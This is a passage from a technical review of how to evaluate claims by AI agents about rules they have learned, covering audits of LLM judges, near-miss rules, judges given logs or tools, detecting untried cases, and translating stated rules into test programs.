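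| Huang, recalled formulas | GPT-4.1 | 135 | majority of five experts | kappa 0.77 |
| Bertolazzi | 12 models, each in its own games | about 100 for each model | one annotator | kappa 0.34 to 0.98 |

The first two rows look like the best results, and the first can be put on the same scale as the others. Jhaveri and colleagues drew 100 announcements that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. With that split, chance agreement is exactly one half, so agreement on 198 of the 200 corresponds to a kappa of 0.98.

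Because of this sampling, the figure measures how often an acceptance or a rejection was right, which is different from sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge accepted 100 of every 1,000 announcements. If both errors in the audit were false acceptances, then 2 of those 100 acceptances would be wrong, and the judge would have accepted only about 0.2% of wrong claims. If both were false rejections, then 18 of the 900 rejected claims would be correct. The judge would have accepted 100 correct claims and missed 18, a sensitivity of 85%. The paper doesn't report whether the two errors were false acceptances or false rejections.

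Zheng and colleagues had their two raters score 99 explanations, 33 at each score level. The raters agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.795, and the judge agreed with each of them about as well. That makes the judge a reasonable substitute for a third rater, but it doesn't show that the judge or the raters were right. Because the true rules were known, there was usually a correct answer when the raters disagreed, and a careful third reading could have found it.

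Huang and colleagues used the majority label of five experts, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The judge's agreement with that label fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. Their second judge had the simpler task of deciding whether a formula that a model wrote from memory had the same structure as the published one. Its kappa was a little lower, at 0.77.

The word game's categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so the annotator consulted it for that game. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest kappa and GPT-5.2-Chat the highest.

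Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked whether bad verdicts made agents lose. They marked a game as having an error if either of two sampled verdicts, one on a test and one on a guess, disagreed with the annotator. The odds of winning were about 12% lower in those games, but the uncertainty interval ran from 34% lower to 18% higher. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the effects of different errors could cancel out. An agent wins when the judge accepts its guess, so a false acceptance counts as a win, while misleading feedback on a test makes a win less likely.

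Yang and colleagues used no human annotation, so they could not measure how often their judge was right, even though their results depend heavily on its verdicts. The judge found the claims in 41 of GPT-6-Astra's 42 reports well supported, but credited only 8 reports with the full law. In one room, where red balls attract each other, the agent established that the balls it tested attracted one another, but not how the force changes with distance or whether it applies to other red balls. This counts as a failure under the rubric. A judge with a looser standard of correctness could have given the same reports a much higher score, and without an audit nobody can say how consistently this judge applied its standard.

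### Why the figures differ

These studies differ in too many ways to determine exactly what each factor contributes, but some likely causes are clear.

The strength of the judge matters. All twelve judges in the word game used the same prompt, yet the gap in kappa between Mistral-Small-24B and GPT-5.2-Chat is very large. Part of the gap may come from the mix of guesses, because each model judged guesses from its own games, and the models won anywhere from 12% to 75% of them. A lost game contains only rejected guesses, so the weaker players' samples had far more wrong guesses than right ones. This imbalance lowers kappa even when the judge is no worse, but probably not by enough to explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.34.

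The judge model's strength can't fully explain how well it does, however. Llama-3.3-70B is much older than GPT-5.2-Chat and did poorly on JudgeBench, yet it did as well in the number game as GPT-5.2-Chat did in the word game. It had the advantage of guidance written for each rule, and the rules used precisely defined concepts, such as even numbers. In the word game, whether "food" means the same as "things people eat and drink" depends on how WordNet's compilers drew up the categories, and a sensible judge might not share their choices.

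The most important difference is probably how many near-miss rules each audit contained. Jhaveri and colleagues print three announcements from the number game that the judge rejected:

| True rule | What the agent announced |
|---|---|
| All cube numbers | a geometric progression with a common ratio of −3 |
| All positive | an arithmetic sequence |
| Contains a prime | the sum of the first two is twice the third |

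In each case the announcement belongs to a different family of rules altogether. Almost any judge could reject it by noticing that the two sentences are about different things. (The two rules in the first row do agree on nearly all random triples, but a judge that compares descriptions needs testing on rules that are close in meaning.)

The paper doesn't report how many of the 200 announcements were near misses. Many could have been, because the hidden rules included similar ones, such as "all odd", "exactly two odd" and "at least one odd". They also included "descending" and "non-increasing", which differ only in whether they allow ties and give the same answer on 99.5% of triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100. In the audit, one accepted announcement for the rule "descending" was "The numbers are in decreasing order". The judge and the researcher both reasonably called it correct. If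 the rule had been "non-increasing", the same announcement would have been a near miss and a better test of the judge.

The examples from the machine game are harder. In one, the machine needed objects 0 and 3, and the agent claimed that it needed all four objects. The two rules agree on 13 of the 16 ways to place the four objects. In another, the machine switched on when exactly one of three objects was present, and the agent wrote that it switched on "if any one of them is present". Someone might read that as "exactly one", but the judge had instructions to count ambiguity as an error, so it rejected the answer, and the researcher agreed. If these examples are typical, the 199 out of 200 in this game is better evidence about near misses than the 198 out of 200 in the number game.

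The word game was designed to produce near misses by drawing its opening examples from a narrow category inside the true one. For almost every model, more than half of the hypotheses it tested were too narrow. The judge must often decide whether a guess like "vertebrate" is close enough to "animal", so even an equally good judge would probably score lower in this game.

Suppose a judge treats every near miss as completely correct and makes no other mistakes. The next table gives the score it would get in different audits. For the two graded scales, a near miss is an answer one level below full marks, and the audit has equal numbers of answers at each level.

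| What the audit contains | Measure | Score of the faulty judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct claims, 98 unrelated ones, 2 near misses | raw agreement | 99% |
| 100 correct claims, 50 unrelated ones, 50 near misses | raw agreement | 75% |
| Three levels, as in Zheng | ordinal alpha | 0.73 |
| Five levels, as in Huang | weighted kappa | 0.96 |

The first row reproduces the number game's 198 out of 200. A judge that accepts every near miss could therefore have produced that result if only two near misses came up, but so could a judge that handles near misses perfectly.

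The last row may be more surprising. Huang and colleagues used quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing neighbouring levels counts one sixteenth as much as confusing 0 with 1. This is sensible for an evaluator who cares about the average score. But a judge could mark every nearly complete law as complete and still score 0.96, above the 0.84 that the real judge reached. The 0.84 therefore doesn't show whether the real judge can tell a nearly complete law from a complete one, a distinction an evaluator needs in order to know whether an agent has learned the whole law.

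The 0–2 scale has the same problem, though less severely. At least a third of the sample in Zheng and colleagues came from the middle level, so their audit included many partly correct explanations. The audit would be much more informative if it reported how often the judge scored a 1 as a 2.

### What an audit needs to contain

An audit should include many near-miss rules and report the judge's errors on them separately. A handful is not enough, because a judge that wrongly accepts one near miss in ten has a 12% chance of making no errors on 20 of them, but only about a 0.5% chance on 50. The near misses should include broader, narrower and partly overlapping rules, since a judge may be good at spotting one kind and poor at another.

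The report should give a count for each of the four outcomes instead of a single agreement figure. If the researchers sampled by the judge's verdict, they also need to report what share of all claims the judge accepted, because readers can't calculate sensitivity and specificity without it. When there are only a few errors, printing them in full takes little space and helps readers more than giving a more precise figure.

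At least two people should label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and ideally none of them should have written the guidance. They need the exact definition of the true rule, including how it treats zeros and ties. If a program can run both rules on every possible case, it can settle disagreements between the labelers.

The sample should cover the agents and conditions that the study compares. The 200 announcements in the number game came from 11 models playing under three sets of instructions, or about six announcements for each combination. That is enough to show that the judge works in general, but far too few to show whether it judges one model's phrasing more leniently than another's, which would distort the comparison between models. Even small error rates matter when, as in this game, an agent needs only one acceptance in 45 tries.

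Real announcements may not supply enough near misses, so it makes sense to write some. For the number game, an evaluator could write five correct paraphrases and ten near misses for each of the 16 hidden rules, using the other rules for ideas. That makes 240 claims, 160 of them near misses, with labels known in advance. At ten seconds each, a second person could check them all in 40 minutes. Invented claims tend to be tidier than the ones agents produce, so they should supplement a sample of real announcements and be reported separately.

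## Asking a judge to check the stated rule against a record of outcomes

Without the true rule, the judge can still check whether the record of outcomes supports the stated rule. The student in the 1960 experiment had five triples that all fitted her rule, but the rule was wrong. The prompt therefore has to specify whether the judge should look only for contradictions or also assess whether the record gives good reason to prefer the stated rule to others.

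### Eight trials that fit two rules

For example, a simulated machine might have a lever, a lamp and a tray that can hold any whole number of kilograms from 1 to 10. After eight trials, an agent states that the lamp lights whenever the lever is up. A rival rule is that the lamp lights when the lever is up and the tray holds less than 6 kg.

| Trial | Lever | Weight | Lamp | Stated rule predicts | Rival predicts |
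|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 2 kg | on | on | on |
| 2 | up | 5 kg | on | on | on |
| 3 | down | 3 kg | off | off | off |
| 4 | up | 1 kg | on | on | on |
| 5 | down | 8 kg | off | off | off |
| 6 | up | 4 kg | on | on | on |
| 7 | down | 1 kg | off | off | off |
| 8 | up | 3 kg | on | on | on |

Both rules predict all eight outcomes, so the judge should call the stated rule "consistent with the record" rather than "learned", because the record supports the rival equally well. Any finite record will fit some rival rule, as the plus and quus example showed, but this rival is an ordinary rule about a machine, and a single trial could rule it out.

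To reach that verdict, the judge has to find the relevant trials, work out what the rule predicts for each, compare the predictions with the outcomes, and identify which cases the agent never tried. The untried cases are easy to miss here because the agent did try a heavy load in trial 5, but with the lever down, where both rules predict that the lamp stays off.

The two rules differ on 5 of the 20 possible settings. If the agent had picked settings at random, its eight trials would have missed all five about 10% of the time, since 0.75⁸ is about 0.10. In general, if a random trial has probability r of revealing a difference, the probability that N independent trials all miss it is

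$$(1-r)^N$$

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies this formula to language models that write programs to predict how a simulated machine behaves. In one simulation, a cart moves along a track until a wall stops it. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs reached it, so there is a 0.79 probability that 100 random runs would all miss it. Whenever the sample contained no collision, the model wrote a program that left out the wall and still passed the check against the sample. A planner using the program then drove the cart into the wall and kept it there.

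When the samples from this simulation and a similar one with a pendulum did show collisions, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. So the models could usually find these rules, but they lacked the evidence when the samples showed no collisions.

Some untried cases don't matter. In another simulation, a patch of ground freezes a moving object at its edge, so no run can show what happens inside. Aguilar Martín proves that a rule wrong only about the inside fits every possible log, and that the mistake is harmless because it never affects the planner's choices.

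### What the judge has to see

A judge that sees only the claim can assess only whether it sounds plausible. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of this limit by giving the same judge the same text twice, once alone and once with the source it was supposed to be based on, and changing nothing else. In one case, an assistant had three passages about house extensions and told a user that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. When the judge saw only this cautious answer, it passed it three times out of three. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

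The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 human-labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

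Much of the improvement came as false alarms (sound claims that the judge flagged) fell from 43% to 15%. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones.

Giving the judge the wrong evidence can be worse than giving it none. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different item. An evaluator could make the same mistake by attaching the log of another episode, or one from before the environment's rule changed. Summaries are also risky, since asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful. These tests used articles and passages,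 so the effects may differ in size for logs of trials.

Bad verdicts also do damage if the agent acts on them. In a test of instruction following, a model's first responses met 84% of their requirements. After the model revised them using reports from a judge that was not given the instructions, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, they met 87%.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a similar comparison on logs of agents' actions. A script handled customer-support requests correctly, for example by looking up an order, checking that it qualified for a refund, and issuing the refund. Mohammadi then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of these runs. In 200 of them, the fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. An agent that skips the eligibility check, for instance, can still send the same reply. The table shows how many runs each judge flagged.

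| Judge | Fault, reply unchanged (200 runs) | Fault, reply changed (100 runs) | No fault (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 109 | 75 | 33 |
| 14B model, every step | 200 | 57 | 0 |
| 8B model, every step | 197 | 100 | 100 |

The 109 in the top row is not evidence that the judge detected faults, because those replies were identical to the replies in the fault-free runs they came from, and the judge flagged both versions equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of fault-free originals a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. On these faults, the difference is zero for the judge that saw only the reply and 1.00 for the 14B judge that saw every step. The 8B judge caught nearly all the faults, but it also flagged nearly all the fault-free runs.

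The 14B judge also had instructions to check each step. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference fell to 0.69. So an evaluator should put the log in the prompt and tell the judge to check each step.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a program found faults in 13 of these runs; all 13 had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 and 4 of the other 47. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show which judge is better on natural faults, but they do show that a perfect score on planted faults can be misleading.

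An evaluator can easily make a similar pair for claims about learning by changing the outcome of trial 4 in the lamp log to "off" and asking the judge about both versions. Only the edited log contradicts the stated rule, so no human needs to label the two versions. If the judge gives the same answer for both, it isn't using the log.

### Finding the relevant events in a long record

An agent's log can be much longer than a record of eight trials. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on long outputs using a benchmark they built, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items consists of an agent's output, one criterion, and a human's label for whether the output meets it. One such criterion is that a coding assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the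 word fragments that language models read), and logs of coding agents, which average 49,400. The table shows balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |

The coding logs are longer, but they also contain failed attempts, repairs and changes of state, so length alone may not explain the lower scores. People also scored four points lower on the logs, and the weaker judges dropped far more, so a judge's score on short texts is a poor guide to how well it will judge a long log.

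These scores come from favourable conditions. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, and had the judge assess one criterion at a time. When they put four or five criteria about a coding log into one prompt, every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. "Does this log support the rule?" also combines several questions. Majority voting over repeated verdicts helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, since voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

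Another option is to shorten the log. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Anyone filtering a log of trials should select them only by what the agent did, never by the outcome. Keeping only the trials where the lamp lit would remove any trial where the lever was up and the lamp stayed off, which would refute the stated rule.

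### Working out predictions and comparing them

The word-problem experiment showed that models can state an arithmetic formula correctly and still miscalculate with it. A judge can make the same kind of mistake when it applies a stated rule to a trial. Vague rules are also hard to check. "Heavy loads can stop the lamp" makes no definite prediction for 8 kg, so a judge has to invent one to compare the rule with trial 5.

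Peng and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes by hand and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge treated partial evidence as enough, and sometimes it added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In the lamp example, a judge might pass a rule that fits only six of the eight trials, or fail a correct rule because the agent never explained how the lamp works.

A judge can also go through every step without comparing anything. Some of the faults Mohammadi planted were invented statements in the final reply. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log. The step-checking judge listed all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no fault. Of the four invented statements, the judge caught one all 8 times it appeared, an apology that offered a voucher. It caught the other three only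 once in 42 runs.

Code is more dependable when the comparison is mechanical. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a coded checker and a model judge on 120 computer tasks, using the same checklist for both. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The checker had the further advantage of reading the application's final state directly, while the judge worked from the agent's trace and screenshots.

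### Noticing what the agent never tried

If the agent never tried a case, the log contains nothing about it for the judge to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a similar problem using transcripts of medical consultations and the notes written from them. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge setups, this happened 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

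Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable for spotting omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking each one against the note worked better, but still missed most omissions. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

The missing medical facts were in the transcript, but an untried setting may not appear anywhere, so the judge has to think of it. Models are also poor at this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing.

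It therefore makes sense to list the possible cases before involving the judge. For the lamp, a short program can produce this grid:

| Lever | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg | 6 kg | 7 kg | 8 kg | 9 kg | 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | on | on | on | on | on | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried |
| down | off | not tried | off | not tried | not tried | not tried | not tried | off | not tried | not tried |

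The judge can now read where the gap is. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that this kind of marking helps. They gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models they tested are old now, but the results on medical notes suggest that models still have trouble noticing what is missing.

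Many environments have too many settings for a complete grid. In that case, the evaluator can list plausible rival rules and have a program search the log, for each rival, for a trial where it and the stated rule predict different outcomes. If there isn't one, the evaluator can't use the log to tell those two rules apart.

A judge can also notice a gap and still give the wrong verdict. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but give a definite answer anyway. A judge that may answer only YES or NO has to give a definite answer.

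### Judges that can query the environment

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log sometimes lacks the evidence a judge needs to decide. For instance, a log of mouse clicks may not show what a finished slide looks like. One remedy is to give the judge tools to inspect the environment.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much this helps, using 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state, then let the judge explore it. They scored the judge with F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that were successful with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

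Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely between tasks, and GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but fewer than 2 on databases, probably because the text of a database command already shows much of what it does. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the log alone, so a stronger model can partly make up for having no tools. Allowing more rounds of interaction also raised scores, but more reasoning did not reliably raise them.

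These scores are less impressive than they look. If half the attempts in a set were successful, a judge that accepted every attempt would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than the average for either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools. The paper would be more useful if it reported how often the judges accepted failed attempts. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges that carry out their own checks, although their benchmarks mostly measured which answers people prefer.

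In the lamp example, a judge with access to the machine could raise the lever with 10 kg on the tray. If the lamp stayed off, the stated rule would be wrong. If it lit, that would rule out the rival rule and every other rule that only adds an upper weight limit. The evaluator should record such trials separately from the agent's own, because they help show whether the rule is true, but the agent didn't have that evidence when it made its claim.

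### Setting up the check

If the log has a fixed format, code should do the counting. Once someone has written both lamp rules as short programs, a few more lines of code can show that none of the eight trials contradicts the stated rule and that the two rules predict the same outcome in every trial. The judge can then be used for questions that depend on language, such as whether the claim is definite enough to test and which rival rules are worth considering.

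The judge should number the trials it relies on. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors. A program can then confirm that each cited trial exists and had the outcome the judge reported. The allowed verdicts should each require specific evidence:

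| Verdict | What the judge must cite |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | a trial whose outcome differs from what the rule predicts |
| Not tested | a plausible rival, and a case missing from the log on which the two rules differ |
| Supported against the listed rivals | for each rival, a trial that it gets wrong and the stated rule gets right |
| No clear prediction | the words in the claim that leave the outcome open |

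An evaluator can check whether the judge uses "not tested" properly by taking a log that distinguishes two rules, deleting the trials that distinguish them, and seeing whether the verdict changes to "not tested". For the lamp log, the verdict should already be "not tested", with a note that no trial combined a raised lever with more than 5 kg.

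## Turning the stated rule into predictions and testing them

Once a language model has rewritten an agent's stated rule as a program, an evaluator can test the program on held-out cases instead of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The main remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the rule.

### From a sentence to a program

Jhaveri and colleagues used this method in their number game, alongside the judge that marked announcements. They wanted to know how often agents tested triples that fitted their own current rule. For each test, they gave the agent's latest announcement to a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote a short Python function that takes three whole numbers and returns True or False. In the paper's example, the announced rule is that the gaps between the numbers are positive and get larger. The function returns True for 1, 2, 4 and False for 1,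 3, 5.

If a function failed to run, the coding model received the error message and corrected the function, repeating this until it worked. All eleven agents mostly tested triples that fitted their own rule. Under the standard instructions, the agents made between one and five tests that did not fit for every seven that did.

One of the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts, half "fits" and half "does not fit", and agreed with 197. Agreement for the machine game was also 197 out of 200.

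This audit checked each verdict on a single triple, so it is weaker evidence about whether the functions were right. In two of the printed examples, the announced rule is that the numbers strictly decrease, and the triples tested were 9, 6, 3 and 1, 2, 3. A function that wrongly allowed ties would give the right answer for both. The share of functions that matched their announcements on every triple could therefore be well below 98.5%.

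The repair step catches only functions that crash. One of the hidden rules is "all end with 1", and the obvious translation checks whether each number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. In Python, −81 leaves a remainder of 9 and −9 leaves a remainder of 1, so this function would reject −81 and accept −9 without an error. The researchers' own program for the rule avoids this by dropping the minus sign first. The faulty function is wrong on only 14,000 of the 8,000,000 triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100, so a few dozen random checks would probably miss the mistake. Running every translation on the opening example would catch it, because one of the games opens with −1, −81, −91, which the faulty function rejects.

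A separate model call can also check whether a rule has been translated correctly into a test. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns corrections given to coding agents into lasting rules, drafts a check for each rule, along with examples that comply with the rule, violate it or fall outside it. A separate call then decides whether the draft keeps the rule's meaning, and labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. A draft that fails can be revised up to three times.

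The translator should never see the true rule, so that it can't read the right answer into a vague claim, as a judge might. Most mistranslations will then cause false rejections, because an error is much more likely to make a correct rule wrong than to turn a wrong rule into the right one. A vague claim can still be wrongly accepted, though, because the translator's usual reading of it may happen to match the true rule.

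### Which cases can expose a wrong rule

Klayman and Ha worked out which tests can refute a stated rule, depending on how it differs from the true rule. A positive test is a case that the stated rule accepts, and a negative test is a case it rejects.

| Stated rule, compared with the true rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| narrower | never expose the error | can expose it |
| broader | can expose it | never expose the error |
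| partly overlapping | can expose it | can expose it |
| disjoint | always expose it | can expose it |
| identical | no error to expose | no error to expose |

The student who believed in "add two each time" was in the first row, so no positive test could have refuted her rule.

An evaluator who doesn't know which row applies can still work out which kind of test is more likely to succeed. Suppose the stated rule accepts about as many cases as the true rule, and call that share of all cases p. Every case the stated rule wrongly includes is then balanced by one that it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are among the cases it accepts, and the wrongly omitted ones are among those it rejects. If f₊ is the chance that a random positive test exposes an error and f₋ is the chance for a random negative test, then

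$$f_+ = f_- \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Klayman and Ha defend people's habit of running positive tests, which use cases that they expect to fit the rule. If the stated and true rules accept equally many cases, a positive test is more likely to expose an error than a test of a case expected not to fit. It is five times as likely when one case in six fits the rule, and 99 times as likely when one in a hundred does. The habit fails in the 2, 4, 6 task because the stated rule accepts far fewer triples than the true one.

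Which cases to check can also depend on which error is worse. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about missing someone good should check the applicants judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, it makes more sense to check people who tested negative.

An evaluator who knows the true rule can also draw cases that fit it and check whether they also fit the stated rule. Of the 1,313,400 increasing triples of integers from −99 to 100, only 196 increase by two each time, so almost any triple drawn from the true rule's cases would refute "add two each time". These tests find the same errors as negative tests, but much faster when few cases fit the true rule.

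The agent's own tests are a poor substitute for cases the evaluator chooses. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' word game, the agents' hypotheses were mostly too narrow, and models that relied more on positive tests, which try cases that fit the current hypothesis, won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). An evaluator who reused those tests would also miss cases that fit the rule but not the hypothesis.

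### How many cases it takes

As in the lamp example, a wrong rule that differs from the true one on a fraction d of all cases passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. A 95% chance of catching the error therefore requires about 3/d tests. If a rule passes 100 random tests, the evaluator can fairly confidently rule out an error rate above about 3%, but not one of 1%.

An agent might say "strictly increasing" when the true rule is "never decreasing". The two rules differ only on triples that never decrease but contain a tie, such as 3, 3, 5. Of the 8,000,000 triples of integers from −99 to 100, 1,353,400 never decrease and 1,313,400 strictly increase, so the rules differ on 40,000, or 0.5%. The number of tests needed to tell the rules apart depends heavily on how the triples are chosen.

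| How the evaluator picks triples | Share that expose the error | Tests for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| at random from all triples | 0.5% | 598 |
| at random from those the stated rule accepts | 0% | no number is enough |
| at random from those the stated rule rejects | 0.6% | 500 |
| at random from those the true rule accepts | 3.0% | 100 |
| at random, using only the numbers 1 to 5 | 20% | 14 |
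| by choosing 3, 3, 5 | 100% | 1 |

The fifth row works because ties are common when there are few possible numbers. With N possible numbers, these two rules differ on exactly 1/N of the triples. A small range can therefore reveal mistakes about ties with little testing, although it would miss a mistake that involves only large numbers.

Rules that few cases fit are even harder to test with random cases. Nine integers between −99 and 100 are cubes, so only 729 triples fit the rule "all cube numbers". A function that always returned False would have about a 91% chance of agreeing with this rule on all of 1,000 random triples, so an agent that had learned nothing about the rule could get a perfect score.

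A good test set for the number game would include triples with ties, zeros and negative numbers, some triples that the stated rule accepts, and some that the true rule accepts. It would also include, for each plausible rival rule, at least one triple on which that rule and the true rule give different answers. Random triples are worth adding because they can reveal mistakes that nobody thought of.

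In a small enough domain, the evaluator can compare the program for the hidden rule with the program translated from the agent's announcement on every case. Jhaveri and colleagues ran their hidden rules on all 8,000,000 triples when they built their games, and they also had a translated function for the announcement before each test, so they had most of what they needed to mark announcements without a judge. Checking all of the nearly 119,000 announcements on every triple would take almost a trillion comparisons, but a short list of well-chosen triples would eliminate most wrong rules, and only the remaining announcements would need the full comparison. This would establish whether the two programs agree, but the evaluator would still need to check that the translation was right.

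The questions in a short quiz need to be chosen especially carefully. In *Schema* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra had to find which strings of the letters a, b, c and d fit a hidden rule. It wrote each guess as code and checked it against its whole history. It first guessed that strings must end in "a", then that they must also start with "a", and finally that they must contain more a's than b's. It then had to classify eight new strings in a quiz.

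A rule that is wrong on 10% of the strings the quiz could include would still get all eight right about 43% of the time. All twelve of the agent's practice queries also fit a rival rule, that "a" must be more common than "b" and at least as common as "c" and "d". The two rules give different answers for "acc", but both would get full marks on a quiz without such a string.

### Comparing rules by simulated play

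Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested twelve models on a version of Eleusis, a card game in which the player tries cards one at a time, learns whether a secret rule allows each one, and eventually guesses the rule. The benchmark has 26 rules, such as "only aces" and "colours must alternate". Louapre decided against using a model to judge the guesses because it might be biased or make mistakes on edge cases.

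Each secret rule is a Python program, and a language model translates each guess into another Python program. Starting from the current position, the computer plays 100 random continuations of up to 40 turns each. At every turn it checks whether the two programs agree about all 52 cards. The guess counts as correct only if the two programs never disagree, which takes up to 208,000 comparisons to check.

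When a rule depends only on the card being played, checking every card at every turn covers the rare cases. For example, a function that always returns False would fail immediately against "only aces". The method is weaker when the rule depends on a rare sequence of earlier cards. A guess that is wrong only after four aces in a row would probably pass, because few random continuations contain such a run.

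Starting from the current position also affects what counts as correct. Suppose the true rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. Only red cards can follow, so the benchmark accepts "only red cards" as a correct guess. Louapre argues that it would be unfair to penalise an inference that fits everything the agent could have seen. This is reasonable for scoring the agent's reasoning, but the same guess would fail in a new game that opened with a black card. If the claim is that the agent has learned the game's rule in general, the evaluator should also run the comparison from fresh starting positions.

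Because the check needs no human effort, Louapre could apply it to the models' tentative rules as well as their formal guesses. Each turn, the models gave their best current rule and their confidence in it, and the program checked every rule given at least 50% confidence. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Some correct rules may have been mistranslated and marked wrong, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. An agent's confidence is therefore weak evidence that its claim is true.

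### Predicting from the explanation alone

When an explanation is hard to write as a program, an evaluator can instead give it to a second model that hasn't seen the experiments and ask that model to predict outcomes. If the predictions are good, and the second model couldn't have made them without the explanation, then the explanation must have contained something useful.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li et al., 2025) provides ten simulated environments for this kind of test. In one, the agent learns how the length of a dugong, a marine mammal, depends on its age. In another, it learns how people choose whom a driverless car should save. The agent, called the scientist, runs ten experiments and then writes an explanation of limited length. Another agent, called the novice, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without running experiments itself. The novice is always GPT-4o.

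The novice made larger errors than the scientist that had written the explanation. Explanations helped with animal growth but much less with moral judgments. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current agents explain what they have learned. The design is still useful because comparing the novice with the scientist gives a rough measure of how much knowledge the explanation didn't convey.

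The novice could also do poorly because it misunderstood a good explanation or calculated badly, or do well because of what it already knew. The guidelines for human participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) include an example of prior knowledge helping. Participants predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. In the example, the explanation says that Rede Globo is a Brazilian television network, and the participant predicts that the model will say the network's anchors speak Portuguese. The quoted explanation doesn't mention Portuguese, so the participant supplied that part from prior knowledge.

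The remedy is to first measure how accurate the predictions are without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model sees a question, another model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts the other model's answer to the follow-up. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The improvement is a better measure of the explanation than the final score. To test a learning claim, the evaluator could ask the novice to predict the dugong's length before and after reading the explanation.

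Describing the environment in neutral terms also reduces the role of background knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues have a version of their tasks that hides the subject. For example, the agent is told only that it will receive three values, not that they describe delayed and immediate rewards.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tested its own system on seven of the ten environments and found that the novice test scores had very high variance. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with several explanations and several runs of the novice before comparing agents.

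### Where prediction tests fail

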